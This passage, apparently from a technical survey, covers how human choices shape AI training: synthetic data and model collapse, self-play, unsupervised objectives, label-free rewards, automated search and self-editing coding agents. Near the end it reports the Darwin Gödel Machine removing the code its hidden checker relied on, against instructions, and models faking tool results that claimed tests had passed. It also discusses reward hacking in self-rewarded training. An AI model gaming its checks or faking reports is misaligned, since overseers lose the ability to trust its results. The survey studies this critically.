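People are then needed mainly to check the judge, which takes far fewer labels. If a judge agrees with lawyers 90% of the time, 1,000 labels from lawyers are enough to measure that rate to within about two percentage points, even if the judge goes on to mark millions of answers. But the check holds only for answers like those in the sample, and a search can drift towards answers that are less like them.

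### Synthetic data and model collapse

Models can write training examples as well as judge them. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) caused alarm about such synthetic data with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the cycle. Later models predicted the real text less well than the first and began to produce sequences that the first would never have produced. The researchers called this model collapse. In its early stage, models lose the rare cases, and by the late stage their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

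Sampling alone is enough to cause the early stage. Suppose one document in 1,000 deals with a rare type of contract, and each generation of models writes 1,000 documents. The chance that none of them deals with it is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If that happens, the next model and its successors have no data about the subject to learn from. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed in a random 10% of the original data in every generation, the damage was minor.

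The main reply was *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024). They pointed out that most earlier experiments threw away the old data in each generation, while real developers tend to add to what they have. They trained series of small language models on short children's stories both ways. Test error rose with each generation when new synthetic stories replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to it.

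A simplified linear model explains the difference. Let $c$ be the error of the first model, trained on the original data. After $n$ generations,

$$E_{\text{replace}} = c\,n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} \le c\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,c$$

If each new batch of data is added to the earlier ones, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the total. Its errors then shift the result about a tenth as much as they would if that batch were used alone, and add about a hundredth as much squared error.

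The protection was incomplete, since error in the image models still rose slowly and the generated faces lost minor details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the "real" stories in the language experiments, so those experiments show the value of keeping the original data more than the value of human writing.

Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "model collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one case, image error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because error had risen at all, while another said collapse had been avoided because error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the reply, conclude that the catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, but that the loss of rare cases is a serious threat.

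Later work has mostly studied which synthetic data to use, and how much. Meta's *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models. With large data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary text, and mixtures with generated textbooks showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the best share of synthetic data was about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and about 25% for one with 6 billion. *K2-Horizon* (2026), however, reports that ordinary web text becomes more useful as models grow. Developers still have to find the right mixture for each case by experiment.

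The quality of the generating model also matters. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) reports experiments in which good synthetic text helped a model that later trained on real text, while poor synthetic text left it worse off even after the real training. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress. But such proofs concern simplified models, and the gains at Meta came from real models with finite budgets.

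People still shape synthetic training data. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a fully synthetic training corpus, but its generation started from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. *K2-Horizon* reports that at a scale of trillions of tokens, synthetic text easily falls into a few repetitive patterns. To prevent this, its developers defined "diversity knobs", separate features of a prompt that a program sets at random. Ten knobs with five settings each would give nearly ten million different prompts. The developers also kept solutions with wrong final answers, because such a solution contains thousands of tokens of valid steps and only a few mistaken ones. This is reasonable for training data, but the same wrong answers in a test would reward the wrong candidates.

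### Generated environments

Building a practice environment by hand is slow, and AI tools can save a lot of time. An employee of a leading AI company said at a workshop described by Toner and colleagues that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement-learning environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. He still decided to make the environments and used the tools to do it.

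A thousand environments also need a thousand evaluators. If one in ten evaluators had a loophole, the model would learn to exploit a hundred of them. A person can't study them all closely, but can check a sample and the environments where scores rise suspiciously fast.

Suppliers of human data have noticed the shift. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor bought Deeptune in July 2026. Deeptune designs such environments, which some researchers expect to replace human feedback for certain tasks, according to 茄子.

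### Self-play without outside examples

A model can also write its own training problems. Programs have long learned board games by playing against themselves, which works because the rules determine who wins. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to reasoning, running Python code to check the model's answers.

One language model both proposes the tasks and solves them. It writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, the input is 3 and the output is 7. The system can turn this into three kinds of exercise: predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives 7, or reconstruct the program from several inputs and outputs and a short description. Python checks the answers. The model earns a reward for correct solutions and another for useful tasks. If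 it solves a task in a share $\bar{r}$ of its attempts, the reward for proposing that task is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Tasks that it always or never solves earn nothing, and hard but solvable ones earn the most.

This training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6. On mathematics alone, however, the self-taught model scored 39.1, below the 45.8 of a model trained on 484,000 selected examples.

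The "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to this last stage of training. People supplied the base model, which had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code. Zhao and colleagues also chose Python, the three kinds of exercise, the reward rule and a list of forbidden software packages. They provided one starting program, which returned its input, although the model could have begun without it. People also made the tests that showed the improvement.

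Self-play is less stable without an external tool, such as Python, to check the answers. R-Zero, another system from 2025, takes the solver's most frequent answer as the correct one, so a mistake that the model makes consistently becomes a label. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on mathematics problems. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9, while four common warning measures, including the variety of the output, gave no clear signal.

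Wang and colleagues proposed a better warning. After each round, they fit a small language model to that round's questions and answers, and measure how much harder the next round's material is for it to predict:

$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(\mathcal{D}_t) - \bar{\ell}(\mathcal{D}_{t-1})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the material from round $t$, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average difficulty of predicting it. When $C_t$ is close to zero, the system is producing little that is new. $C_t$ reached zero in round 3, one round before the peak. A program can calculate $C_t$ without any labels, but confirming that the warning was right required problems with known answers.

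A small amount of human data can steady the process. In Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, the model is given a few human examples when it writes new questions, and the solver trains on a mixture of human examples and generated questions. With 5% of a collection of 232,000 examples, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 over nine tests, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero and 56.0 for a model trained on the whole collection. But a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 50.7 with the same 5%, compared with 54.3 with the whole collection. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) concludes more generally that a system with no new outside information will eventually run out of things to learn, so it should seek some out.

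The most radical version removes even the pretrained model. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started with two networks with random internal numbers. A generator wrote programs in a minimal programming language, and a learner practised predicting their output. The researchers considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but random noise would have earned a high reward, so they tried several alternatives. They chose one that favoured programs that changed the learner in the same direction as its recent progress. The learner got steadily better at predicting real text, images, music and speech, none of which it had trained on.

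These networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unclear how far the method will scale. A network may discover repetition or arithmetic from programs alone, but it can't learn through self-play who owns a building or what a court decided last year. Facts like these have to come from people's records, or perhaps from instruments and robots.

### How bad data shows itself

Label errors limit the score that even a perfect candidate can get. Suppose 5% of the labels in a test of yes-or-no questions are wrong at random. A perfect candidate would score 95%, and a candidate that is 90% accurate would score 86%. The gap between two candidates would shrink by a tenth, so the company would need more examples to detect it. Consistent errors do more harm. If the lawyers who wrote the labels all misread the same clause, a candidate that learns their mistake will beat one that reads the clause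 correctly. One sign of consistent errors is that several strong models, built in different ways, give the same "wrong" answer. Another is a score higher than the quality of the labels should allow. Independent experts can then relabel the disputed examples.

Leakage occurs when information from the test reaches a candidate before the candidate is tested. If 100 of the 1,000 test questions are also in the training data, a candidate that memorises them can raise its score from 90% to 91%, twice the gap the company was trying to detect. A fresh test will expose this, as it did with the noise filter tuned to five test signals. Leakage can also come through people's choices. Cowsik and colleagues never trained their networks on real data, but they chose the learning rate and other settings by performance on real text and DNA, which they acknowledge as limited leakage.

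Unrepresentative samples are harder to notice because the average score can stay high. If a rare type of contract makes up 1% of the test, only 10 of 1,000 questions concern it. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 50% on those questions would lower the overall score by 0.4 points, less than half a standard error. Repetitive synthetic data can hide the same problem. The *K2-Horizon* team checked for repetition by compressing their text, since less varied text shrinks more, and comparing the result with natural text. This can reveal a lack of variety but not which cases are missing. Scoring each important group separately is the direct check, but at 90% accuracy it takes about 1,000 labelled examples from a group to measure its score to within two points. The company has to decide which groups justify that much labelling.

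## Unsupervised training and the choices behind it

Labeling data is expensive, so developers do most of a large model's training without labels. In this unsupervised training, which researchers also call self-supervised, a program might hide part of an example and score the model's guess at the missing part. People still choose the examples and the goal, and decide how to judge whether the trained model is useful.

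### Two goals computed from the data

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word (strictly, the next token). The program shows the model the start of a text, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the program looks up the word that really came next. For a text of $T$ words, the loss, which training tries to lower, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

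where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual word $x_t$ after reading the words before it. A word that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.

Contrastive learning, which is common for images, trains a network to match two altered versions of the same picture. The SimCLR method, from *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), crops each picture at random, distorts its colours and blurs it, then does so again with different random settings. The network turns each version into a list of numbers, called a vector. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, give a common form of the loss:

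$$L_q = -\log \frac{\exp(q \cdot k^+/\tau)}{\exp(q \cdot k^+/\tau) + \sum_{k^-} \exp(q \cdot k^-/\tau)}$$

Here $q$ and $k^+$ are the vectors of the two versions, each $k^-$ is the vector of a different picture, the dot product measures how similar two vectors are, and $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 and there are two other pictures. If the matching versions have a similarity of 0.9 and the others 0.1, the loss is 0.34. If all three similarities are equal, the loss is 1.10.

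### What people decide anyway

Neither formula contains a label, but somebody has to make at least six decisions before and during training:

1. The corpus and its filters. In one small language-model project, a switch from one filtered web collection to another cut training time by 27%, according to Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *AutoData*.
2. The objective. Next-word prediction teaches a model to continue text, and contrastive learning teaches it to tell pictures apart.
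3. The differences to ignore. In contrastive learning, these follow from the alterations, or augmentations, that the program applies.
4. The size of the model. Larger models usually predict better, so the loss alone gives no reason to stop at any size. Somebody has to set a budget.
5. When to stop. More training on fresh data usually lowers the loss too, by less and less.
6. The test of usefulness. A low loss doesn't show that a model can answer questions about contracts.

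The choice of augmentations shows most clearly how a preference gets into training without labels. *Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020), a review, concludes that augmentations entirely determine which features the network keeps. Xiao and colleagues measured the effect on about 125,000 photographs of 100 kinds of object. After contrastive training, they froze the network and used labels to train a simple classifier on its vectors. Without rotation among the augmentations, the classifier correctly picked a photograph's orientation from four options 61.1% of the time. Adding rotation lowered this to 43.3%, because it taught the network to treat rotated copies as the same. Accuracy at naming the objects also fell, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

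Such a loss matters for some uses and not for others. A program that turns photographs the right way up needs the information about orientation that training with rotation removes. Changes of colour and brightness are standard augmentations, yet *Feature Dropout* (2022) points out that colour can distinguish bird species and brightness can show the time of day. Xiao and colleagues write that without labels there is "no way to know" whether to use rotation. Their method produces several vectors for each picture, each sensitive to one kind of alteration and unaffected by the others. It raised accuracy on 1,010 species of plants and animals from 36.2% to 44.0%, though accuracy on the 100 kinds of object fell slightly to 79.2%. The method keeps more information, and the labels in the later task determine which of it the classifier uses.

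### Colour or shape

A toy example shows why data alone can't settle such questions. A program must sort four cards into two pairs of similar cards: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. It represents each card as two numbers, the first 0 for red or 1 for blue, and the second 0 for a circle or 1 for a square. It scores each possible pairing by adding up the squared distance between the cards in each pair, and a lower total is better.

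Pairing by colour gives a total squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2, and so does pairing by shape. Putting the red circle with the blue square gives 2 + 2 = 4. The data rule out the mixed pairing but leave the other two tied, and a thousand more cards of the same four kinds would not break the tie. If the programmer writes blue as 2 instead of 1, the total for pairing by shape rises to 8 while the total for colour stays at 2, so the cards are grouped by colour. A contrastive learner whose augmentations scramble colours would instead group them by shape. In both cases, the preference comes from how a person set up the problem.

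Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a much more general result of this kind. A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers tracks one factor in the data, such as an object's colour or position. The theorem assumes that at least two hidden factors, $z_1, \dots, z_d$, generate the data and that they vary independently:

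$$p(\mathbf{z}) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(z_i)$$

Under this assumption, infinitely many reversible functions $f$ mix the factors so that every number in $f(\mathbf{z})$ depends on every original factor, yet $f(\mathbf{z})$ has the same distribution as $\mathbf{z}$.

Two factors that follow independent bell curves, with mean 0 and variance 1, make this concrete. Define

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

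Then $u$ and $v$ also follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, but a change in $z_1$ alters both. For any program that draws pictures from $z_1$ and $z_2$, a second program can start from $u$ and $v$, recover $z_1$ and $z_2$, and draw the same pictures with the same frequencies. A learner that sees only the pictures can't tell which program made them, however many it sees. Any numbers it finds that separate the factors of one program will mix the factors of the other.

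Unsupervised learning may still work despite the theorem, which concerns arbitrary ways of generating data. Real data may have a structure that the right assumptions can exploit. But those assumptions, which researchers call inductive biases, have to be built into the method and suit the data.

Locatello and colleagues then tested six existing methods by training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. Each model compressed an image into ten numbers and rebuilt the image from them, and each method added its own penalty to encourage disentanglement. They tried six strengths of each penalty and 50 random seeds, which fix the random starting point of a run. They then scored the models with six measures of disentanglement, all of which needed the true factors.

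The method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed, so a run with poor settings could beat one with good settings if it had a luckier seed. Measures that need no labels, such as the error in the rebuilt images, did not reliably identify the good models.

Settings that worked well on one set of labelled images transferred poorly to others. With the same images and the same measure, settings chosen using one random seed did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% with different images, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the measure was different too. Even with perfect settings, a developer would still have needed a way to tell which seeds had produced good models. More disentangled models also did not reliably need fewer labelled examples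 to learn a later task, although this expected saving had been a main reason for wanting them.

### Labels from the model itself

A pretrained language model already has strong preferences. It has read a vast amount of text in which people treat some claims as true and some replies as helpful, and this can break ties that the unlabelled examples leave open. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used this to have models label their own training data. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for labels that fit together in the model's view. It gives a labelled set $D$ the score

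$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - I(D)$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives to label $y_i$ for example $x_i$ after reading all the other labelled examples, $D_{-i}$. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. If one example marks "honesty is more harmless than lying" as true, for instance, the model will expect writing correct code to be more harmless than cheating on tests.

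The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight. It picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck.

Models trained on these labels judged solutions to school mathematics problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for models trained on correct labels. The figures for common misconceptions were 90.9% and 92.0%. When judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, models trained with the method reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on crowdworkers' labels. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human preference labels. It matched a version trained with production-quality human labels on average, scoring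 higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

To get these results, people still wrote the description of what to judge and the rules for contradictions, for example that A can't be better than B while B is better than A. Without that rule, the search on helpfulness almost always gave every example the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless. The method also failed when the preference people wanted was not in the model. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. A stronger model would not help here, since nothing in the poems or the instructions reveals that preference.

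The theoretical paper *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that the labelling step is unsupervised but the pipeline as a whole is semi-supervised, and that the pipeline works when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generates the data.

More realistic data cause further problems. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods that use no labels, or labels only from an easier task. They asked for labels of whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched correctness. As in the colour-or-shape problem, the methods picked the feature that stood out more to the model instead of the intended one.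 Adding a note that some character agreed with one solution to a mathematics problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points, while adding extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five.

Canavan and colleagues also trained the methods to detect malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. No method trained without labels had more than a 75% chance of ranking a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, compared with 50% for guessing. A method trained on labelled examples of a much easier task reached 87% with the larger of two models. When the data mixed mathematics with political opinions, which have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics.

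The researchers could see all this because they had the true labels. The method is meant for tasks too hard for people to label, where a failure could go unnoticed until it caused harm. People who can't label a task may still be able to check related cases or notice that the labels follow the wrong feature, but these checks are weaker than comparing the results with true labels.

### Rewarding agreement and confidence

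Reinforcement learning normally needs a correct answer or a working test to determine the reward. Label-free versions base the reward on the model's own output. In majority voting, which R-Zero used, the model answers a question several times and earns a reward each time it gives its most common answer. Other versions reward answers that the model produces with high confidence. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically that all such methods make the model more likely to give the answers it already favored.

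For majority voting, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. If one round of training ran to completion with a fixed reward, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2 and $p$ starts at 0.6, it rises to 0.75, then 0.86, then 0.92. Real updates go only part of the way. The formula doesn't mention whether the answer is right, so the same process strengthens correct and mistaken majorities.

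He and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on a set of mathematics problems. At first, training on majority votes did at least as well as training on true answers. Later, accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising, which is reward hacking in the sense used for evaluators. They varied four main settings across five kinds of reward, and nearly every version eventually declined. With the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

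The form of the reward affected how the model failed. One version multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so the model learned to write answers that were too short. If each word has a probability of 0.9, for example, a ten-word answer scores 0.35 and a twenty-word answer scores 0.12. Versions that averaged confidence over the words encouraged repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting.

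Yet wrong majorities often do less damage than the formula suggests. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain that each update adds up the changes suggested by a whole batch of questions and applies the total to the same internal numbers. With batches of ordinary size, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In one batch, the update made correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong.

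Errors cancel in this way if they point in unrelated directions. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the rewards, below one half, is reversed at random, the expected update is

$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,G$$

where $G$ is the update from correct rewards. At 30% errors the useful part shrinks to 40% of its size but keeps its direction. When Wilson and colleagues reversed the same share by a rule that favoured certain lengths of answer, the errors added up and the update went wrong. Widely shared misconceptions would do the same. So the error rate alone, which is what a small labelled sample usually measures, can't show whether a label-free reward is safe to use. Someone also has to examine whether the errors have something in common.

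The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, only three answers changed between right and wrong, and the model became surer of its original answers to the rest. But training on single problems with mostly wrong rewards could still correct answers to other problems. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when a model trains on the same questions repeatedly until errors accumulate, which would help explain a collapse after several passes. Even without a collapse, their model trained on true answers ended up doing better on new problems.

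He and colleagues found that training on small, specialised data sets is safer, since it changes the model's behaviour only locally. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes another safeguard, which combines majority voting with a reward for novel reasoning. For long training, He and colleagues recommend rewards from outside the model, such as a compiler, a proof checker or the next words of a real text. These rewards don't require a label for each answer, and they don't become less reliable as the model grows more confident.

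### Letting a program choose

By 2026, automated search had made several of these choices, sometimes better than people had. Agents could write data filters, combine training objectives and tune settings. But a search still needs a measure of success, and somebody has to supply that measure or decide where it will come from.

The AutoData system shows how much the measure matters. Meng and colleagues gave language-model agents a pool of 553 million web documents and asked them to write programs that select 2.6% of it. To score each program, the system trained a 125-million-parameter model four times on a sample of the documents the program selected. The agents produced 1,200 candidates. In models of up to about 900 million parameters, data chosen by the winning programs led to better text prediction than data chosen by several human-designed filters. But the programs beat random selection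 by at most 0.2%, and that advantage disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters. The pool had already been heavily filtered, which left little to gain and made the human-designed filters worse than random selection.

Meng and colleagues ran the search with two measures, the loss on held-out text and the average result on 22 tests of reading, common sense and general knowledge. At the smallest size, the program chosen for its test results did best on those tests but predicted text worse than random selection did. The program chosen for text prediction was best at that and about average on the tests. The test results are noisy and their gains were not statistically significant, but the agents had no basis for deciding which measure should count. The held-out loss needs no labels, but it still reflected earlier human choices, because the held-out text came from the same pool, which NVIDIA had built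 with a pipeline designed by people.

Agents have also chosen data for other kinds of training. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026), they selected pictures and captions for CLIP, a contrastive model that learns to match the two. An agent beat the best published filter in the comparison. In a second task, agents picked 10,000 examples from 665,000 to teach a model to answer questions about images. The best agent averaged 33.7 points after ten rounds, against 33.3 for the best published method with the same budget. Most agents adjusted how much data came from each source and seldom tried a new kind of method. They explored more widely when the instructions required them to cite, apply and adapt earlier research. In this work people were better at setting the agenda for the search than at carrying it out, though a better model could change that.

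In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026), agents choose the data sources and design the processing themselves, for example by turning a model's wrong answers into corrected solutions. Programs can also learn augmentations. *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances* (2022) describes a program that learned, without labels, to crop each image to suit the size of the object in it. Its designers had to keep the variety of crops within a reasonable range, because otherwise the program could have made the matching task trivial by hardly altering the images.

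AI agents have designed training objectives. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, one agent's method improved a model without labels by rewarding consistent answers. However, the agents' methods were ranked by a score based on hidden labels.

Programs can vary a model's size within a budget and stop training when the loss on held-out text stops falling. A stopping rule is harder to automate when the reward comes from the model itself, because that reward may keep rising after accuracy starts to fall. As with R-Zero, the program then needs problems with known answers, or a warning signal that somebody has checked against such problems.

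The test of usefulness is the hardest choice to hand over to an AI system. A further search could select whichever of text prediction and the 22 tests better predicts how well a finished model answers lawyers' questions about contracts. But the lawyers' questions would then be the test of usefulness, and the company would have chosen them because it wants to use the model for contracts.

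## Setting the search space and the starting point

A test can only rank the candidates that a search produces. Before the search begins, someone has to decide which candidates it can produce, and usually supplies a first one to build on. If the best model for questions about contracts needs an operation that the search can't use, the search won't find that model however long it runs.

### How quickly a space grows

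Suppose a candidate is a sequence of ten steps, and each step is one of five operations. The number of possible candidates is

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

or about 9.8 million. With fifteen operations it is $15^{10}$, about 577 billion, which is some 59,000 times as many.

A larger space can make good candidates much harder to find. Suppose 1,000 of the 9.8 million candidates are good and each test takes a minute. Random sampling would need about 9,800 tests on average to find a good one, which would take roughly a week. If the ten extra operations add no good candidates, the average rises to 577 million tests, or about 1,100 years. A better search method would be faster in both spaces, but the larger space is worth the extra search time only if it contains better candidates, and the designer has to guess in advance whether it does.

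Architecture search usually keeps the space small by designing only one building block, called a cell, and repeating it to form the whole network. In a standard space for language tasks, each cell has eight nodes, and each node applies one of four operations. That gives $4^8 = 65{,}536$ ways to assign the operations, before counting the ways to connect the nodes.

### Architecture search against random search

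In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one neural network to design others. The designing network wrote a description of a new network, and a program trained the new network and measured its accuracy. Reinforcement learning then made the designing network more likely to write descriptions like the successful ones. The best design misclassified 3.65% of the photographs in CIFAR-10, 0.09 percentage points fewer than the best earlier network of a similar type. The search also found a component for processing text that beat the LSTM, the standard design at the time. According to the 2018 survey *Neural Architecture Search*, the search used 800 chips for three to four weeks, or 46 to 61 years on one chip.

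Many methods followed that were more elaborate and needed less computation. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, noticed that few of these studies had compared their method with a strong version of random search. So they drew architectures at random, began training them, and stopped the poor ones early. The best had an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method. On a language task the two were almost equal. DARTS, another leading method, did better than this baseline.

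They then let all the random candidates share one set of trained weights, so the program didn't have to train each network separately. In the search space DARTS used, this version roughly matched DARTS on the photographs and set a new best result for architecture search on the language task.

If random draws do about as well as an elaborate search, much of the useful knowledge must already be in the search space or the training procedure, both of which people designed. Random search in 2019 also had a lower error than Zoph and Le's trained designer had in 2016, so better search methods can't explain all the progress in between.

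Published results made it hard to tell how much of a gain came from the search method and how much from the search space, the final tuning or luck. Li and Talwalkar checked 12 papers from major conferences in 2018 and 2019, and none supplied everything needed to reproduce its result exactly. In some, the researchers had tuned the training of the winning network without documenting how. Most papers reported only the best architecture found, apparently from a single search.

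### Starting from basic mathematics

AutoML-Zero tried to do without the experts' building blocks. Real and colleagues started some runs from empty programs, with labels generated by random "teacher" networks, and evolution rediscovered neural networks and gradient descent, the standard way of training them. Other runs started from a working algorithm. On tasks where that algorithm was prone to memorising its examples, these runs produced something like dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

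People still chose the operations, the tasks, the evaluator and the kinds of random change. They also split each program into set-up, prediction and learning functions, so the search did not have to discover that a learner needs these parts. Even so, acceptable programs were extremely rare in this search space, whereas random search could compete with the leading methods in the hand-made architecture spaces.

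In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed automating far more of the design work. An AI-generating algorithm would learn to produce general AI by searching for architectures, searching for learning algorithms, and generating the environments in which the systems learn. Zoph and Le had worked on the first, AutoML-Zero took up the second, and self-play systems that write their own exercises are a small step towards the third. Clune contrasted this with the "manual" approach to AI and argued that either might succeed first. The proposal would remove people from much of the design work, but somebody would still have to define what makes an environment effective.

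### A program that rewrites itself

Other researchers have let a system edit its own code. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

Their system began with one simple coding agent, which could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. In each round, a fixed rule picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The system used the chosen agent's logs from a coding benchmark to propose an improvement, which the agent then made to its own code. The new version was tested on the same benchmark and joined the archive if it could still edit code. Any agent in the archive could be picked, so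 the search could continue from a version that had done worse than its parent. Two such versions were among the ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the system changed its tools so that it could view selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best. On SWE-bench, the share of tasks it solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share went up from 14.2% to 30.7%.

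The SWE-bench result was comparable to that of the best open-source agent the benchmark's organisers had reproduced. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately made the first agent simple, so part of the gain probably came from catching up with what human designers already knew. But the changes also helped with a model other than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used during the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. Today's models are much stronger and may need less of this supporting code.

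The language model, the benchmarks, and the rules for keeping and choosing agents stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues left those rules alone because evolving them too might have taken exponentially more computing. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive a whole family line of agents is.

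In a separate experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed the metric used to score it. Zhang and colleagues had given it the goal of stopping its language model from faking tool calls. The model sometimes wrote out a fake call with a fake result, such as a report that all tests had passed when none had run. To detect this, the agent's code marked each real tool call with special text, and a hidden checker looked for copies of those marks in the model's own writing. After only two modifications, one agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the marks, against its instructions, so the checker could no longer detect the fakes. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through legitimate improvements.

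Hiding the checker had made such gaming less frequent, but it couldn't prevent this case because the agent could edit the code that contained the marks. Anything a test relies on has to be outside the search space.

### Letting the system choose how to search

In three systems from 2026, people still decide what the candidate is for, but the system determines more of how to search for it. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) evolves the search strategy alongside the candidates. AlgoEvo (Qiu and colleagues, 2026) and AgentDiscover (Farahbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) use coding agents to run the search.

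| System | What the machine decides | What people still set |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | Which earlier candidates to build on or show to the model, and which kind of edit to request | Evaluator, budget, three kinds of edit, first strategy, and the rule for when to change strategy |
| AlgoEvo | When to read, diagnose, edit or test the code | Starting code, the parts open to editing, evaluator, budget, and the formula for choosing which past experience to use |
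| AgentDiscover | Which past attempts to consult, what to try, and when to change direction | Problem description, evaluator, the editable block of code, target score and budget |

EvoX checks progress after every tenth of its budget. If the best score has hardly risen, a language model writes a new strategy, guided by a record of how earlier ones did. Each strategy's own score is

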